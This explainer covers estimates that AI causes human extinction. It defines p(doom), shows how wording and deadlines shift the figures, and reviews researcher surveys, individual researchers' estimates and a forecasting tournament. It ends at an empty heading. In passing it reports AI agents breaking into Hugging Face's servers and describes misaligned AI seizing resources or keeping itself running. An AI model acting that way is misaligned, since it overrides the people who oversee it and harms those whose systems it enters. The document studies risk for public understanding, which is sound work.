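# The probability that AI causes human extinction, and what self-replicating, self-programming AI would require

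## What does "the probability that AI causes human extinction" mean?

The probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction is an estimate of how likely AI systems, or people using them, are to cause the death of every human being. AI researchers, forecasters and employees of AI companies have all offered estimates, which cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, according to the Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, gave a figure of "literally zero" for the years to 2050 in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, who published it as *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*.

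Some of that gap comes from disagreement about the technology. But people who quote numbers have often answered different questions, and readers need some vocabulary to tell which question each person answered.

### The AI in question

The core of a present-day AI system is a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers train the model rather than write its rules by hand. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over a vast set of examples until the outputs improve. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run a copy of the model. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model.

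An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) contrast a system that answers a question and stops with one that chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without asking for approval each time. They also distinguish how much freedom people give an agent from how well it uses that freedom. An agent can have broad permissions and still be bad at long tasks.

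An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be conscious or hate people. A system with a badly specified goal might acquire resources or keep itself running because doing so helps it achieve that goal, though whether it does depends on the system and the limits placed on it.

Many estimates concern AI that does not exist yet. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more popular term for AI that roughly matches people at most mental tasks, but people rarely agree on which systems would qualify.

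### Extinction and its neighbours

In the strict biological sense, human extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not meet this definition, because it would still have to kill everyone else. A disaster that left the survivors unable to have children would meet it only once the last of them died.

Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and technology that sustain today's global civilisation. Humans can survive a collapse and may recover from it, perhaps after centuries. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that recovery need not bring back the same institutions. The collapse is irreversible only if the survivors permanently lose the capacity to build a viable civilisation.

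Permanent disempowerment leaves humans alive, possibly numerous and rich, but without control over their future or a realistic way to regain it. One way this could happen is that people hand decisions to automated systems one at a time, each handover looks sensible, and eventually nobody has a workable way to take the decisions back. Everyday delegation is different because people can still revoke it.

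Existential catastrophe includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Disambiguating Doom* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Each of these outcomes can occur without the others. A collapse with survivors is not extinction, and it need not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild. Disempowerment can happen while the economy is thriving, and extinction can happen without a prior collapse. Even extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if one thinks that some successor could carry on what matters about humanity. Narayanan seems to hold a view of this kind, since he gives a 5% chance that a silicon substrate will have replaced every human body by 2050 but still puts the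 probability of doom at zero. Under the biological definition, his 5% is a chance of extinction.

The overlaps also mean that these probabilities can't always be added. Suppose a person gives 5% to extinction, 3% to irreversible collapse and 12% to permanent disempowerment. Her probability for at least one of the three is between 12% (if the two smaller risks fall wholly inside the largest) and 20% (if the three never overlap). If she counts extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe, her probability of extinction can't be higher than her probability of existential catastrophe.

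### p(doom)

In conversation, most people skip these distinctions and give their p(doom), which is their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People differ on what counts as doom.

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky created. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that wanting to play the hero or get attention was part of the reason. He was not writing about AI in particular, and his examples included the Doomsday Clock. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, also traces the term to 2009 and credits Yudkowsky with popularizing it.

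The term P(doom) came into wider use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, resigned from Google that year and warned that the technology was growing more dangerous. Fortune (2023) reported estimates by Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models with human intentions. Use of the term grew again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. He wondered whether the post drew the reaction it did because it came soon after AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

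The term "p(doom)" is popular but has no settled meaning. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines it as the probability of human extinction. A week earlier, Scribner noted that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The meaning of "x-risk", short for existential risk, also varies. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) states at the start that he uses it to mean only extinction by AI. Some survey questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment.

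Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to stop using the term, and a reader's comment on his post illustrates the problem with an imagined exchange. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment, and Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction. Bob believes disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it as a consequence of having AI, but Alice concludes that he thinks humanity will probably keep control. People can also give the same number and mean different things. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *taboo p doom* notes that one person may picture humans "stripped for their atoms" while another pictures a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies. Preventing the first might take quite different measures from preventing the second.

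### Probability without a track record

The probability that AI causes human extinction is a subjective probability, or degree of belief. It can't be calculated by counting past cases, as an insurer might do for car crashes, because human extinction has never happened and no one would survive to record it. Someone who says 10% means, roughly, that AI-caused extinction would surprise them about as much as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. This belief should change with the evidence and has to obey the rules of probability, but two careful people who know the same facts can still assign different probabilities.

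These forecasts are hard to check. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who measured how well experts predict, dealt with vague forecasts by tying each one to something observable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting doesn't work well when the forecast is about human extinction. If humanity survives past the deadline, that does little to show whether 1% or 20% was the better estimate.

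People who give these numbers often say that they are rough. Hinton put his at 10–20% in 2026 and told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano has asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit, and says he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. A rough number can still be worth stating, because "possible" could mean 0.1% or 60%, and because a number can be used to calculate what is at stake. For example, Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million.

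### How the wording changes the number

In the spring of 2023, Christiano gave different probabilities for two different outcomes. Fortune quotes him as giving "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI, and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. A reader who saw only one of these figures could misunderstand his views.

His written breakdown from the same weeks is more detailed. He gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% to AI takeover, meaning a world governed by AI systems that do not share human values. He gave 20% to most humans dying within those ten years, where "most" meant more than half, so even this figure is not a probability of extinction. It divides into 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive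 kind of war. Whether the 9% belongs in the probability depends on what "AI causes" is taken to mean. Christiano would not describe a death as "from AI" if AI had merely sped up the technological change that led to some other disaster.

Several of those numbers also carry a condition. They start the clock when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and say nothing about when, or whether, that happens. A probability of this sort is a conditional probability: the chance of one event on the supposition that another occurs. To get from it to an ordinary probability one needs the chance of the condition as well. Writing *E* for extinction by a given date and *H* for the arrival of HLMI by that date,

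P(*E*) = P(*E* if *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* if not *H*) × P(not *H*).

Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance of HLMI by the date and a 50% chance of extinction if it comes. Another thinks there is an 80% chance of HLMI and a 12.5% chance of extinction if it comes. If neither sees any risk from AI without HLMI, both will report a 10% chance of extinction, even though they disagree about how fast the technology is moving and how dangerous it is. King similarly complains that people arguing over p(doom) may actually disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI, whether AGI would soon become superintelligent, or how hard a superintelligence would be to align, and may not notice that they are addressing different questions.

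The probability also depends on what people do about the danger. Christiano's main figures assume that developers and governments make a realistic effort at prevention. He said the chance that human-built AI takes over would be about 50% with no effort to avoid it, against 15% with the effort he expects. So a campaigner who says "95% unless governments act" may agree with a colleague who says "about 30%, all things considered". If the campaigner thinks there is a two-in-three chance that governments will act, and that their action would remove the danger, his overall estimate is 95% × 1/3, or about 32%.

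### Ten per cent by when?

The deadline is the easiest part of an estimate to get wrong when repeating it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but about a week later Shendruk, in an article critical of such numbers, restated his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

Converting each claim into a yearly risk shows how much this matters. If the yearly risk is a constant *h*, humanity's chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A 10% risk over ten years means that (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 1.05%. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the same yearly risk gives a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. Multiplying 74 by 1.05% would give 78%, which is too high because the risk in a late year counts only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

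The table applies the same calculation to other claims, counting from 2026. The last row uses the lower bound of an estimate by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit. Business Today, in *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, quotes him as putting the chance that humans do not have another decade at more than 50%.

| Claim | Risk per year | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
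|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 22% | 54% |
| 10% by 2030 | 2.6% | 23% | 47% | 86% |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 50% | 81% | 99% |

"10% this decade" and "10% this century" thus differ about sevenfold in yearly risk. This comparison assumes a constant rate, which few people who give estimates believe in. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where King also posted *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a commenter described people who expect today's language models to fall short of AGI but think that AGI, when it comes, will be hard to align. They would give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Someone who sees nearly all the danger in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence could consistently say 10% for this decade and 12% for the century. An estimate for the century must be at least as high as one for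 this decade, because the century includes the decade.

Some estimates have no deadline. King mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills humanity at any point in the future. Over a long enough period, any constant yearly risk above zero makes extinction nearly certain.

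## What do AI researchers say, in surveys and in public?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It has kept its questions almost unchanged, so readers can compare answers from different years. Journalists who write that "AI experts" put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10% are often quoting one of these surveys. There were also earlier polls, including one that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013.

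### The four surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), respondents gave 5% to "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" and 10% to a bad outcome. AI Impacts did not ask about extinction separately.

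AI Impacts added a question about human extinction in 2022. In the general version, researchers estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline and without assuming HLMI. AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. About 17% (738 people) replied, but only 149 of them answered the general version. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 15.7%.

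The 2023 survey was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) collected the addresses of everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They offered each person $50 and got 2,778 replies, 15% of the addresses that worked. On the general question, the median answer from 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

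AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

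| Survey | General question: median | General question: mean | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | not asked | not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

Opinion probably moved less between the last two surveys than the doubling of the median, from 5% to 10%, suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median that far. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. For the general version, the share was at most half, since the median was 5%, and a year later it was at least half. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points. The newer answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they are little evidence of what researchers made of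 the events of 2025 and 2026.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the most worried of them changes her answer from 62% to 90%, the mean rises to almost 22% and the median stays at 5%.

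The real answers look much like this. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers from 2023 to compare them with AI models' answers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so roughly one researcher in twenty put the risk at or near zero, and another one in twenty put it at 70% or higher. Nobody can answer below 0%, so very low answers can't offset very high ones in the average.

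The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not reach a consensus, so it is misleading to report either the mean answer of 16% or the median of 5% as what AI researchers think. Most of them gave much less than 16%, though a large minority were far more worried than the median respondent.

### What the wording does

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. About half got a general version. A quarter got a version that named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and another quarter got the general version with the words "within the next 100 years" added. Random groups of this size should hold much the same views, so a large difference in their answers is probably due to the wording.

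Almost everyone also answered the older question from 2016, about the long-run effects of HLMI.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, supposing HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

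AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, by its lead researcher Katja Grace, cites the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. They do show that the typical answer doesn't depend on one wording, but the answers aren't very consistent with one another.

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction or disempowerment. A terrorist could also use an obedient AI to design a virus. The second probability in the table should therefore be no higher than the first, yet both its median and its mean are higher. No respondent saw both versions of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap also appeared in 2022. Perhaps respondents gave higher probabilities when the question named a cause because that made the outcome easier to imagine.

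The last row is even odder. It covers any extremely bad outcome, and respondents were asked to assume HLMI, which ought to raise the probability, yet its mean is little more than half that of the general question. The format may explain some of this, because dividing 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes requires people to think about the good ones, and filling in a single box about extinction does not. Some respondents may also regard disempowerment as less than extremely bad, like Bob in the first section's imagined exchange, who expected AI to take control from humans and didn't mind.

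Adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the answers. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within those 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

### When researchers expect HLMI

Forecasts of extinction by a certain date depend on when the dangerous kind of AI arrives, and researchers' answers about this vary greatly with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked others for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

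A second, much bigger difference appeared when some respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. The gap is puzzling because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for it. They suggest that people may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or that working through particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, made full automation seem harder.

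A researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction by a given year depends on when she expects advanced AI, as well as on how dangerous she thinks it is. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction if machines can do everything people can, and no risk otherwise. The 2023 HLMI dates give a 50% chance of such machines by 2047, so her estimate of the chance of extinction by then should be at most 5%. The dates for full automation give a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116, which lowers that maximum to somewhere between 1% and 5%.

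The results also depend on how the answers are processed. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

The move towards earlier dates still seems real, though. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found their expectations for human-level AI stable. The large shift came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Even the HLMI framing that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

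### Objections to the surveys

About 85% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't take part, and about 90% didn't in 2024. If people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about its future, the results will make researchers look more worried than they are. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when asked about extinction. Women were less likely than men to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate pushes the overall estimate down.

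AI Impacts' best evidence that campaigners didn't produce the 5% median comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else. This doesn't account for researchers who ignored the survey because they find the topic silly. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and guesses that such people are a small share of those who didn't respond. In an informal 2024 poll of non-respondents, two of the 12 who replied gave this kind of reason among others, but 12 replies are too few to settle the question.

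If respondents who have barely considered the question give the same median as those who have, 5% may be what people write when asked about something alarming and improbable. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and the extinction question is one of many. Someone who means "very unlikely" might write 5% even if one in a million is closer to their view. In a study by Karger and colleagues, one group's estimates of extinction were lower by a factor of almost a million after its members saw the odds of rare events such as death by lightning.

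AI Impacts answers that a person who has a tiny probability in mind and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though one would expect lower numbers if thinking about it made people less worried. This second point is weaker than it looks, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject. Grace says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. She thinks they are useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

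A simpler objection is that the surveys ask about extinction or severe disempowerment together, so they don't measure the probability of extinction alone. A respondent who answers 10% may mean a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of disempowerment in which everybody lives. AI Impacts accepts this. It chose the broader wording because it cares about anything that amounts to the end of humanity, and it says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the answers. The surveys therefore give only an upper limit on respondents' estimates for extinction alone, and the median of those estimates could be far below 10%.

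Some critics suspect that AI Impacts shapes its surveys to please funders who are worried about AI. Grace replies that she has little reason to flatter anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it is used to pay respondents to reduce bias. She writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and then put it back in. Her reply addresses deliberate distortion, but people who think the risk is important could still choose questions that bring it to mind. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the questions, so sceptics can check for themselves.

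### Other groups, other numbers

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, estimated the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The AI Impacts surveys covered a similar outcome, and the 2100 deadline should, if anything, make the summit group's estimates lower.

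*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports still higher estimates from people who chose to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered form of the general question, and the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. The result shows how much an estimate can shift when respondents select themselves, and few people would take it as evidence that the risk is 50%.

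Superforecasters, on the other hand, give much lower estimates than experts on AI, for reasons that the next section takes up.

Extinction ranks lower in surveys that cover AI risks more broadly. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the one by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. When asked to name their main concern in their own words, 3% of the researchers named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still be more concerned about false information, which is already here. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI-made falsehoods such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

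Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent poll on self-improving AI, in which the news site Cybernews questioned a small sample of 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not plausible at all. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 10% expected it to be extremely bad. These percentages can't be compared with the others, because "major risk" covers much more than extinction and "somewhat plausible" isn't a probability.

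Researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI progress. In December 2024, 34% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and the same share said faster progress would. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop it. But the questions and respondents differed between the surveys.

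### What individuals said in September 2026

The public argument of autumn 2026 was mostly about individuals and their probability estimates. It began when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, but his colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and gave the estimate described in the first section, more than 10% within ten years.

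Hubinger's deadline differs even within one article, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), which gives it as "within the next decade" in the body and "this decade" in the summary at the top.

Other researchers followed, answering a variety of questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of their estimates together, including a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes what Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, whose detailed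 2023 estimates appear in the first section, gave no number this time.

| Person | Outcome | Probability | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | AI kills everyone | "could" | end of the decade | none reported |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | extinction | more than 10% | ten years | none reported |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | ten years | none reported |
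| Nanda, Google DeepMind | extinction | at least 10% | none reported | none reported |
| Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | extinction | about 50% | none reported | none reported |
| Williams, OpenAI | extinction | 70% | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Christiano | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "meaningful risk" | "very near term" | none reported |

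Williams's estimate is the most extreme and the most hedged. Spread evenly, 70% over three years is a risk of about 33% a year, about thirty times the rate that Hubinger's 10% implies. But Williams's estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown of AI, so his overall estimate could be much lower. Geoffrey Irving's 50% has no such condition, but it also has no deadline, so it could refer to this decade or to any time in the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers to argue without a percentage. He claims that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, but this leaves open how likely they are to build it.

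Some researchers put the risk near zero, though none of them appear in the table. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best known of those who dismiss the fear of extinction. Some less famous researchers also put the risk at zero in the 2023 survey.

### Who speaks

Several of these estimates came from filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It interviewed 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had released 12 of the interviews when the Czech site SMARTmania covered them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says the interviewees are not a representative sample. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree,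 and members of safety teams are over-represented.

This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If one in ten of these worried researchers agrees to be filmed, and one in a hundred of the others, the film will include 20 worried researchers and 8 unworried ones. Even if everyone filmed is sincere, viewers will see a group in which 71% are worried, compared with 20% of the company's researchers.

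Career choice has a similar effect. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. Someone who thought the risk was zero would have little reason to take a job like his, so safety researchers' high estimates are partly why they became safety researchers. Their estimates may also be higher because they know more about the danger than others do, and we can't tell from the estimates alone how much each factor contributes.

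People who go into AI tend to believe in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which could make the predicted dates for advanced AI too early. Employees of AI companies also have salaries and shares to think about. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. It is hard to say which way this bias would run, because a company gains if the public thinks its product is safe but may also gain if the public thinks it is immensely powerful.

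The surveys don't establish what people inside the leading companies believe either. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the organisers of the 2024 survey think it under-represents researchers at these companies, which have been publishing less and less at the six venues. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from the companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical than the company staff. Company staff may see something the academics don't, or people who expect dramatic progress may go to work where they think it will happen. Finding out how common Hubinger's view is at Anthropic would require asking a random sample of its staff one question that specifies an outcome and a deadline.

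## What do trained forecasters say, and why do they disagree with experts?

Expertise in AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics and mostly no more than two years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and offered superforecasters and experts money to persuade each other. After four months, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

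### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The rest were mainly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants made their own forecasts and explained them in writing. They also worked in teams, where they read each other's explanations, argued in comment threads and revised their forecasts. Each team summarised its members' main arguments for high and low forecasts. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions, so AI extinction was only one of many subjects they had to think about.

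Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring better the closer those predictions were to the real answers. A participant who put the risk at 5% could still score well by predicting that the superforecasters' median would be about 0.4%. The organisers paid bonuses to people who predicted others' answers well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

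Hadshar cites some evidence that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers also tend to make accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts about 2100. If a group shares a mistake, its members can predict one another's answers perfectly even though those answers are all wrong.

### The forecasts

The organisers counted an event as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is slightly broader than the biological definition. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI-caused events from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

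| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In relative terms, the groups disagree most about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

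Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, higher than their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a fifth of their figure for AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that they rated extinction from AI as more likely because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Several teams doubted that an AI would do this. One team pointed out that about ten thousand people are thought to live in uncontacted tribes, twice the number needed to avoid extinction under the tournament's rules.

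Individual forecasts varied widely. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters' first answers for extinction by 2030 ranged from 0 to 21.9%, with a median of one in a million. The experts also differed in how worried they were. The five AI experts who best predicted other people's answers had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, which is below the median for all superforecasters. The superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates than superforecasters overall, with a median of 0.088%.

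Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups did about equally well at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with each other's views. Their higher scores therefore don't establish that people who are less worried about extinction are better forecasters.

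Superforecasters and experts seem to disagree mostly about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it exists, rather than about when it will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction, so some of the increase may come from other threats.

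Superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction but didn't dismiss the subject. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

Other skilled forecasters have given much higher estimates. Samotsvety, a group known for strong results in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before powerful AI. Only 13 people contributed to that estimate, and a takeover would not necessarily kill anyone. Still, different definitions alone probably don't explain the gap between 25% and the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe.

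### Why so few people changed their minds

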